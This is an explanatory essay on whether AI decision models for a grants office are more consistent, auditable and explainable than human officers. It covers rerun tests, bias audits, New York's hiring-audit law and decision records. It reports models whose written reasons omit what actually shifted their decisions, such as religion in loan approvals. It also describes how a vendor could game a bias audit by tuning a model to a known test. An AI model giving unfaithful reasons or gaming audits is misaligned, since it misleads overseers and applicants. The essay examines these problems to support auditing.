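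Jev's low figure needs some caution because it chose "can't tell" for 99.5% of the questions with no clear answer, which left few answers that could flip. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite a test by Rafe and Das in which swapping yes and no changed about half of Jev's answers. Von's advantage didn't fully carry over to yes/no questions either. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asked 14 decision models which of two responses was better. Swapping the order of the responses changed 7.7% to 12.9% of verdicts for the strongest models and 38.6% for the weakest. However, five hosted models gave the same verdict on 96% to 100% of requests when he repeated them unchanged.

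A model can pass a rerun test even if its answers don't depend on what it is asked. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. The output was "yes" for nearly every pair, even after they swapped the sentences. These answers were almost perfectly repeatable, but half of them had to be wrong because the first sentence can't be the more stereotypical one in both orders.

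Wording can matter as much as order. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 language models 14 ethical dilemmas, each phrased in four ways, such as "they should do it" and "they should not do it". They treat the phrasings as logically equivalent once answers to the negative ones are reversed. They asked each version 30 times, and the gap in support for the action between the most and least favourable phrasings averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably overstates the inconsistency, since someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can reject both statements. Even so, some models supported an action in at least 80% of runs when the question was whether to avoid it.

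The hardship office could make reruns match more often by always putting documents and options in the same order, but an applicant's result might still depend on a layout that somebody chose for convenience. Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities. This doubles the number of queries, but it at least shows which applicants' results depend on the order.

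### Equally accurate models can disagree

Chance can also affect decisions through training, which often involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Engineers control these choices with a number called a seed. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data can therefore disagree often, even about typical cases. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person.

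Suppose the office has two models, and each decides 90% of its 10,000 applications a year correctly, so each makes 1,000 mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about roughly 1,800 applicants (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 10,000), and if their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 2,000. Both models are 90% accurate in all three cases. The office might choose between them by a coin toss and then use the chosen model for years. Even if that model always gave the same decision on the same application, the coin toss would have determined the result for up to 2,000 applicants a year.

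The office would be following a consistent rule, but it would have no good reason to prefer that rule to the other model's. Repeatability can even make things worse for someone the model wrongly refuses. If she applies again to an office with 40 officers, a different officer may handle her file and could approve it, while a fixed model will refuse the same file every time.

How often equally good models give the same person different results depends on how far their mistakes overlap. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that relying on any single diagnostic model leaves some patients with results that depend on a random seed. By contrast, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studied predictions of reoffending, found that even when many equally good models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that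 they disagree far less than a worst-case calculation suggests.

An office can measure how often trained models disagree by training several and comparing their decisions. It could then send the disputed files to people, as the English breast screening programme sends disagreements between readers to arbitration. At 250 files per officer, 2,000 disputed files would require eight officers.

Multiplicity also makes the update test harder to pass. A retrained model may be just as accurate as the old one and still reverse the results of many applicants whose circumstances haven't changed. None of the rerun studies described here repeated its tests a year later, so there is much less evidence about updates than about reruns.

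### Comparing models with people fairly

The figures so far that make models look far more consistent than people come from different tests, so dividing one by the other is meaningless. In the November audit, models got identical questions twice, and the reruns changed 0.52% of choices. In Harris County, similar cases before the same magistrate ended differently 24% of the time, but these cases involved different defendants, and the magistrates sometimes had good reason to treat them differently.

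A better comparison would match rerunning a model with asking one officer to decide the same file twice, and switching to another equally accurate model with handing the file to a different officer. An office that buys a single model has no disagreement between models, just as an office with a single officer would have none between officers.

Rao and Callison-Burch come closer to a shared test, because models and people rated the same work. On a set of learners' essays, individual raters matched the rounded average of their colleagues' ratings 51.4% of the time. Jev matched the human rating 13.4% of the time, and the Decider reached 51.0% in its better format. These figures compare one judge with others, but don't show whether a rater would give the same essay the same grade a month later.

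A like-for-like study would give the officers and the model the same complete files. Officers would decide each file twice, several weeks apart, with names and other surface details changed so they don't recognise it. The model would get the same altered pairs as well as exact reruns, at busy and quiet times, through the service the office would use. Both the officers and the model would also see some files with the documents in a different order, and some pairs of applicants whom an independent panel considers alike. Researchers would compare how much decisions vary among officers with how much they vary among several equally accurate models, then repeat the study a year later with whatever staff and model version the office had by then.

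The study should count the office's final decisions, after any check by a supervisor. If officers would see the model's score before deciding, the researchers could borrow the design of *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions. It randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models, so that a difference in outcomes could be traced to the choice of model.

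Small studies can easily miss rare changes in a decision. If a file has a 1% chance of a different result on each run, five runs will all give the usual result 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 matching runs on that file. With Jev, 300 runs of a 5,000-token file would cost about six cents. No officer could decide one file 300 times, so a study of officers would need many files decided twice, and it could estimate only the average rate at which decisions change.

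The researchers would also need to establish the right decision for at least some of the files, since a model that refused every applicant would pass all four tests.

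## What can an auditor test on a model but not on a person?

A model may consistently refuse some applicants because of their sex, race or neighbourhood. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that auditors can detect this far more easily in a model than in a person, because they can examine how the model was built and then run experiments on it.

They don't expect auditors to learn much from reading code, since the only way to know what an algorithm will do is to run it. They start with a gap in outcomes, such as a firm hiring fewer women than men, and ask how to find the cause. This is hard with human recruiters, even if everyone is honest. In one of their examples, a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications could have mattered, which leaves too few similar candidates to compare.

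### Tracing a gap to its cause

To build a scoring model, people choose the outcome it should predict, the facts about each applicant it may use, and the past cases it should learn from. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that any discrimination by the model must come from the outcome, the inputs or the training procedure, which includes the choice of past cases. An auditor who has all of these can change one, retrain the model and measure how much the gap between groups shrinks.

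Suppose the grants model refuses more women than men. If the office trained it to copy the officers' past decisions, retraining it to predict rent arrears might shrink the gap (whether arrears are the right target is a separate problem). The auditor would then check the inputs. Kleinberg and his co-authors imagine an employer that collects rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges. An auditor could add the missing rankings and retrain the model to see whether they matter.

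Faults in the past cases can be harder to repair. In another example, a manager who feels threatened by very competent women hires women only if they interview badly. A model trained on the firm's employees will then underrate women. Retraining on the same records won't help, because the firm has no performance data on the women it turned away.

Auditors could also look for tampering. They could train their own model on the firm's data and check whether it predicts much better than the firm's model, which would suggest that the firm deliberately built a poor one. Or they could feed the firm's trainer invented data in which Black applicants perform better than white ones. If the resulting screener still preferred white applicants, the auditors would suspect that someone had hidden a bias in the trainer.

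These checks are possible only if the firm keeps the training data and the other components and lets auditors experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Companies retrain some systems, such as web search, so often that they may have no copy of the version that made a particular decision. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, a summary of the argument, notes that storage can be expensive and that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their products work. On cost, the original paper points out that after the 2008 financial crash, US law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

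Later versions of the argument differ in how much they stress this condition. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), by the same four authors, says that algorithms can potentially make discrimination easier to detect "with the right changes to legal and regulatory systems". Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) draws a starker contrast, saying that when people produce a disparity, the causes are opaque and the data are noisy, while an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases can be measured under controlled conditions.

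That contrast fits scoring models better than newer kinds of model. Kleinberg and his co-authors limit their analysis to cases where the trainer, the screener and the training data are all fixed and stored. An office that rents a language model or a decision model over the internet has only the equivalent of the screener. The office can't retrain the model with a different outcome column, and knowing that a language model learned to predict the next token doesn't explain why it turns down more women. An outside auditor of these models has to rely mostly on experiments.

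### Changing one detail

The basic experiment is the counterfactual test, in which an auditor resubmits a case with one feature changed. It needs far fewer cases than comparing different applicants.

Suppose the office approves 30% of applicants from one group and 27% from another. An auditor wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real gap, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. With separate applicants, the number needed in each group is about

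(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards, the middle bracket measures how much approvals vary by chance, and 0.03 is the gap. The two groups total 7,100 applicants, more than eight months of the office's caseload. Even then, the auditor would know only that a gap exists, not what caused it, because the groups may also differ in rent, savings or health.

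Now suppose the auditor submits each file to the model twice, changing only the applicant's group. In 4% of pairs the change turns an approval into a refusal, and in 1% it does the reverse, so the net gap is again three percentage points. The other 95% of pairs give the same result both times and add almost no chance variation. The number of pairs needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 + 0.01 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 430.

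That means 860 runs, which would cost about 18 cents at Jev's prices. Because nothing else in the file changed, the auditor can also attribute the gap to the applicant's group.

Pairing lets the auditor use fewer files, but it doesn't work well on a human officer. Someone who has read about a mother of two with a broken boiler and $1,140 in arrears will probably remember her when the same file comes back under another name. The officer may then repeat the first decision to be consistent, or realise that it is a test. The auditor could send the second version to a different officer, but then some decisions would differ only because officers ordinarily disagree. If that raised the share of pairs with different decisions to 13% in one direction and 10% in the other, finding the same three-point gap would take about 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 files, which is 40% of the office's yearly capacity.

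Changing a name shows only whether the name affects the model's decision. A model could ignore names and still mark down people from postcodes where most residents belong to one group. To detect this, an auditor has to compare how the model treats similarly qualified people from different groups. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such unjustified disparities, whether or not anyone intended them or explicitly considered group membership. As the title suggests, the method also works on people's decisions, so an institution can get this kind of audit without automating.

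### Auditing human recruiters with fictitious applicants

Researchers have run counterfactual tests on people for decades by keeping them unaware that they are being tested. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious job applications with randomly assigned names and count the replies. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) describes a well-known study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent four applications to each of 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago. Applications with Black-sounding names had a callback rate 3.1 percentage points lower than those with white-sounding names.

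Auditing individual employers this way takes a much larger study. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large companies. They aimed for 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. To avoid detection, they left one to two days between pairs. They also gave each applicant a different work history, so no two applications to the same job differed only in the name.

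Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. The gap varied widely between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce about one false alarm among them.

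Even 1,000 applications per company leave a lot of uncertainty. With 500 in each group and a contact rate near 24%, the measured gap at one company has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap. In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sorted 97 of the companies into only four grades to limit how many pairs of companies they would rank in the wrong order. The grades explained 47% of the variation between companies, but reaching that figure required information about each company's industry.

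Correspondence studies also can't show which manager or policy caused a gap, what happened after the first phone call, or whether a particular applicant would have got a call under another name. A counterfactual test on a model can answer that last question, at least if the model gives the same output on every run.

But the researchers didn't need the companies' permission. Their applications went through whatever mix of software and people each company used, so the study tested the whole hiring process. The gaps varied little across the outside systems that ran the companies' hiring websites, and the researchers concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between employers. An auditor who wants to test a model separately usually has to get access from someone who may have reasons to refuse. The hardship office would be hard to test from outside in either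 case, because fictitious applicants would need bank statements and doctors' notes.

### The noise floor

Counterfactual tests on models have become very cheap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations over three days in November 2026. They analysed 58,080 responses. Commercial services charged them $14.68 in total, and the other models ran on their own computer. Each model acted as a doctor, rated a patient's pain and decided on painkillers. Young and Matthews changed only the patient's race and sex between otherwise identical cases, using either an explicit label or a name.

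Because a rerun alone can change a model's answer, the researchers also measured how often that happened, a rate they call the noise floor. The model Gemma 3 12B gave different answers on whether to recommend a strong opioid in 19.3% of pairs in which the patient's identity differed. Taken alone, that figure would exaggerate the effect of identity, because the answers also differed in 17.9% of pairs in which the patient was exactly the same.

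A change rate at or below the noise floor therefore isn't evidence of bias, but the model could still be biased, because the rate leaves out the direction of the changes. Suppose 10% of the office's decisions change on a rerun, half towards approval and half towards refusal. If changing the name also alters 10% of decisions, but 8% become refusals and only 2% become approvals, the new name lowers the approval rate by six percentage points. An auditor needs to count changes in each direction, and needs more pairs when the model is noisy. If noise changed another 5% of decisions in each direction in the earlier example, the auditor would need about 1,300 pairs instead of 430, which would still cost only about 55 cents at Jev's prices.

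Young and Matthews measured average differences as well as change rates. They made 1,386 comparisons between a white man and a patient of another race or sex. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, and none remained significant after they corrected for this across the whole study. Under a less strict correction, six were significant, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered that patient an opioid more often.

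This doesn't prove that the models treat all patients alike. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, the results ruled out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were much less precise, and for some comparisons they could not rule out a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. The choice of model also mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the white male patient got the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, a variation that a hospital would miss if it checked only for racial bias.

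The study also shows that the design of a test can mislead an auditor. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so the test would have found no bias in their ratings even if the models were biased. In another test, Gemma 3 appeared to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a white man's. Most of that difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, and the difference almost vanished with the other, Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only Greg Baker might have mistaken the model's response to that name for an effect of race and sex.

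Other audits have found small but clear effects. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked seven models to choose among five fictional doctors whose names, fees and patient ratings varied at random. Across 40,068 responses, a woman's name raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white names. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons, so an auditor who only read the explanations would have missed these effects. Doctors were also more likely to be chosen when listed first, and the order of options similarly changes the answers of many decision models.

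### Access and known tests

What an auditor can test on a model depends on the access its owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, data, documentation and internal test results.

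The experiments in the previous two sections that change a name, a label or an order need only black-box access. Tracing a gap to the outcome, the inputs or the past cases requires the training records, which black-box access doesn't include. An auditor with only black-box access might therefore prove that the grants model favours men but be unable to say why. She could also miss faults that affect few people. If someone had added a rule that lowered the scores of applicants from one small town, testing 430 pairs of files from elsewhere would never trigger it, but the code or the training records might reveal it.

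A developer who knows the test can also tune a system to pass it. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with Netflix's competition to predict users' film ratings. Netflix gave teams one set of data to build their models and judged the models on another set that it kept secret. If the second set had been public, teams could have tried huge numbers of models until one happened to fit it. A vendor could pass a bias audit the same way. If each version of a biased model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a vendor that tries 100 independent versions has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

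A vendor could also train a model to give equal answers for the names that researchers commonly use, even if the model still favoured some postcodes. Secret test cases would make this harder, but then outsiders couldn't repeat the audit. Gillani and Baig kept their test fixed so that others could run it on any new model with a single command. That makes results comparable over time, but developers can also study a published test. The office could keep some cases private and replace them every year. The auditor would also need to confirm that the vendor submitted the version of the model that decides real applications.

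People behave differently in tests too, which is why researchers running correspondence studies don't tell employers they are being tested. But a company can try a thousand versions of a model in private and submit only the best one, which it can't do with its staff.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried to require audits of this kind. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates receive certain notices.

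According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law leaves it to the auditor, or to bodies that set standards, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Two employers could therefore publish audits of the same tool that tested different things.

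The law does require calculations that compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, but an employer could calculate the same figures for its human recruiters. The law therefore makes little use of counterfactual tests, which are the main advantage of auditing a model.

For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The audit finds no difference between the groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

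*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. That count alone doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside these companies knows how many used a covered tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for companies, says that the comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had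 found one. These were possible breaches of the rules on audits and notices, so they don't show that 17 employers discriminated.

Timko and Schmidt also report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little to look for violations on its own and kept incomplete records, though it has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find biased software, because a rejected candidate sees only her own result and may not know that a tool was involved. Affected people may also be unable to get the evidence they need, and a published audit summary does little to help.

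The city has a similar difficulty with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a separate state audit, which examined the city's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of tools, but an outside auditor still can't test a system that an agency has left out.

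## Does the paper trail show why a decision was made?

Auditors look for patterns across many decisions, but someone who appeals needs to know what happened in their own case. Software could make this easier, because it can store everything that went into a refusal, while an officer usually writes only a few lines of reasons. But automation improves the record of how the office reached a decision much more than it improves the reasons for that decision.

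### What a decision record has to hold

Suppose a decision model gives an applicant a 0.31 probability of meeting the hardship test, the office refuses her, and her appeal comes up eight months later. To reconstruct the refusal, the office needs a decision record with at least eight entries.

| Entry | This applicant's record | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Form, letter, bank statements, page 1 of a two-page doctor's note | Whether the model ever had page 2 |
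| Model version | Release number, serving software, type of chip | Whether a new result on a rerun comes from new evidence or a new model |
| Prompt and settings | Every question in the request, in order | Whether the wording or another question affected the result |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Whether 0.31 should have led to a refusal |
| Output | 0.31 | Whether she narrowly missed the cut-off |
| Human override | None; an officer confirmed the refusal after 20 seconds | Whether a person checked or changed the result |
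| Time | 3 March, 14:07 | Which rules applied, and which documents had arrived |
| Tamper check | A code computed from the other entries | Whether someone edited the record later |

In this example, the scanner skipped the second page of the doctor's note, and a clerk later added it to the file. If the office kept only the updated file, a rerun might return 0.54 and make the refusal look like a malfunction. The full record shows that the model ran properly on an incomplete file. An officer might have noticed that the note stopped mid-sentence and phoned the applicant. *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) points out that a language model can ask for clarification, whereas a decision model returns a value whatever it receives.

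The prompt is easy to overlook. Developers often put several questions about a file into one request to save time, and Delaunay (2026) tested the effect on five downloadable decision models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* With the smallest model, adding a multiple-choice question to the request changed 11.7% of the answers to a yes/no question about the same text. A larger version of that model changed only about 0.1% of its answers, but a third model, larger still, changed 9.2%. Order also mattered in a smaller sample, where the smallest model changed 22.4% of its yes/no answers when that question came second and 0.9% when it came first. If the office had asked about possible fraud just before hardship but recorded only the hardship question, rerunning that question might not reproduce the 0.31.

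The output also needs a label explaining how any confidence score was calculated. Many decision models return a "confidence" alongside the probabilities for a multiple-choice question. Delaunay found that four of the five models calculate it as 1 − *H*/ln *K*, where *K* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread among them. This is not the same as the chance that the answer is right. In one medical example, a model gave its three options probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, and reported a confidence of 0.632. The fifth model uses (*p* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*), where *p* is the highest probability, which gives 0.844 for the same case. An office that sends cases with a confidence below 0.75 to a person would review this case under the first formula but not the second.

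Storing only the winning answer also loses information. Jev usually answers "can't tell" to ambiguous questions about social groups, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotyped answers. An auditor would need all the probabilities to notice this lean.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example of why the threshold belongs in the record. A bank reviews payments that score at least 0.75 for fraud risk. A payment that scores 0.72 goes through without review and later proves fraudulent. Investigators need both numbers to ask whether the score or the threshold was at fault.

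The usual tamper check is a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that logs a hash of every prompt and response, along with the model, settings and time. By default it keeps the hashes but not the text, which protects private data. An office that did the same could confirm that a doctor's note produced at the hearing was the one the model had read, but it couldn't recover a lost note from its hash. It should also deposit the hashes with an outside body, because an employee who can edit both the record and its hash can make them match.

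An auditor with all eight entries and the same hardware may be able to rerun the file and get 0.31 again. Solozobov distinguishes this replay from judging whether the decision was appropriate. The record doesn't show why the office chose 0.50, or whether anyone checked that the model works for people with irregular incomes. It also can't show whether the officer who confirmed the refusal thought about it or just clicked a button.

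*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that institutions should keep records from the purchase and design of a system through to the consequences of its decisions. It stresses that these records should capture what staff actually do, which may differ from the manual. It also warns against storing everything, because irrelevant material can overwhelm reviewers and the files can become a privacy risk.

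### Explaining a number afterwards

Even a perfect record may give the applicant a number without explaining it. Willison asked Jev "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it ranked Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. Nothing in the output showed why.

Researchers can look for the cause by removing parts of the text and measuring how the probability of the decision changes. The simplest method removes one item at a time, but it fails when either of two facts would be enough to produce the decision. For example, a model might refuse anyone who has large savings or has already had a grant this year. If an applicant meets both conditions, removing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so the results would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

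A method called SHAP avoids this problem by removing many different combinations of items and dividing the total effect among them. Delaunay tested it on files with planted rules, so the correct explanation was known in advance. For rules in which either of two facts was enough, ordinary SHAP identified the pair 57.1% to 82.1% of the time. A version that measures changes in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), did so 89.3% to 100% of the time, because log-odds still change noticeably when a probability is close to 0 or 1. On the faster models, an explanation took 512 runs and 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. If 512 runs were enough for a 5,000-token hardship file, the explanation would cost about 11 cents at Jev's prices.

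Running these methods more times won't fix one of their weaknesses. A file with words missing is unlike the text the model learned from, so the model's behaviour on that file may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the original.

Looking inside a model has not yet solved the problem either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that turn a language model's internal activity into descriptions or labelled concepts. A second AI system used the tools to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour. It did no better with any of them than when it only read the conversation.

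Editing the prompt and rerunning the model was more informative. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had misled it. Such an investigation costs $1 to $2, which an office could afford for every appeal. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many explanations built this way are probably partly wrong, but anyone can repeat the edits and check the measured effects.

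### Reasons that a language model writes

An office could ask a language model for reasons instead of bare numbers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons mention what changed the decision. They gave seven language models applications for loans, jobs and university places, varied one attribute at a time, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons.

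Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. It approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion as a factor in either explanation. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped.

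Gender also shifted loan decisions in five of the seven models, always in favour of women, though the models usually didn't give it as a reason. The models date from 2025 and the effects were small, but the example shows a general weakness of written reasons. A tribunal would find either loan explanation sensible on its own, and could see the problem only by comparing the two. Some unmentioned factors may be harmless, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave users of their method to decide which ones matter.

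Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but that working doesn't reliably show why they gave the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models, when they relied on a hint, mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a similar model that had no reasoning training, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both.

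There is better news in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Other models acted as the observers, and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

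For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. For 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model, even a stronger one, which suggests a model's own explanations contain some information unavailable from outside the model.

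But about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve and kill the men. An office could reasonably use such explanations as clues, but no single one as proof of what caused the decision.

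### How well people explain themselves

People also give reasons that have little to do with what influenced their decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

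The finding is less decisive than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. A shopper might inspect the pairs from left to right and keep the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. That shopper is comparing quality and can truthfully say so.

Nisbett and Wilson describe another experiment that is closer to the work of the grants office. Students read the file of a woman applying for a counselling job and rated her on qualities such as sympathy and intelligence. The researchers varied facts in the file, including her looks and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' accounts of which facts had influenced them bore little relation to the actual effects, except for the ratings of intelligence. Their accounts closely resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file, so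 they seem to have relied on common beliefs about what influences such judgements. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations beat outsiders' explanations, but the two tests are too different to conclude that people explain themselves less well than models do.

In choice-blindness experiments, people explain choices they didn't make. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the switches. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

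Hall and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on moral opinions, in which 160 people rated statements and then discussed their answers. Before the discussion, the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. Participants in these experiments had no rulebook to apply and little at stake, so an officer deciding a real case might do better. Still, the experiments show that a fluent, sincere reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice.

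Most of us still feel that we understand how other people make decisions. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a decision, such as judging a defendant's risk of reoffending. Participants then tried to explain the process and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell further when the decision-maker was a person, which suggests that they had overestimated their understanding of people more. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people project their own way of thinking onto other humans. An applicant might therefore feel that a new model had made an office's decisions more opaque, even if she had never known how its officers decided.

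### Why institutions ask for reasons anyway

Katherine Strandburg points out, as do Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, that institutions demand reasons because individual minds are opaque. So even if an office's officers can't explain themselves, it may still lose something by replacing them with a model that can't either.

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Strandburg argues that explanations matter to the institution as well as to the applicant. Large organisations divide the work between people who set goals, people who write criteria and people who apply them, and these groups depend on explanations from one another. Suppose an office records savings above the limit as the reason for 30 refusals in one month, and a supervisor notices that most of those applicants had set the money aside for a funeral. The office can then change the rule. If a model had returned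 30 low probabilities instead, staff might not have spotted the pattern.

Written reasons also limit what an officer can do. She may dislike an applicant's accent, but she has to find a ground for refusal that fits the rules and the file, and sometimes there isn't one. When a lawful ground does exist, though, she can cite it whatever her real motive. The two loan explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 passed this check in the same way. Whether a person or a model wrote them, reasons can show that a decision was justifiable, but not that it had a proper cause. To find the cause, an auditor needs counterfactual tests, which work much better on models than on people.

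Courts look at more than the reasons given for a decision. Cobbe and colleagues explain that English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Judges mostly review the process, including whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and had the facts right. A decision record could make some of these questions easier to answer than an officer's notes do. It would show, for instance, if the second page of a doctor's note never reached the model.

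An office could try to combine the two by having an officer write reasons for each of the model's refusals. Those reasons would be the officer's own if she reconsidered the file and could reverse the result. But if she had only the model's score and an instruction to justify it, she would be much like the participants who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics apply a double standard by asking more of algorithms than human deciders could provide. We ask a judge for reasons in terms of aims, beliefs and evidence, not for a description of how her brain works, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be of a similar kind.

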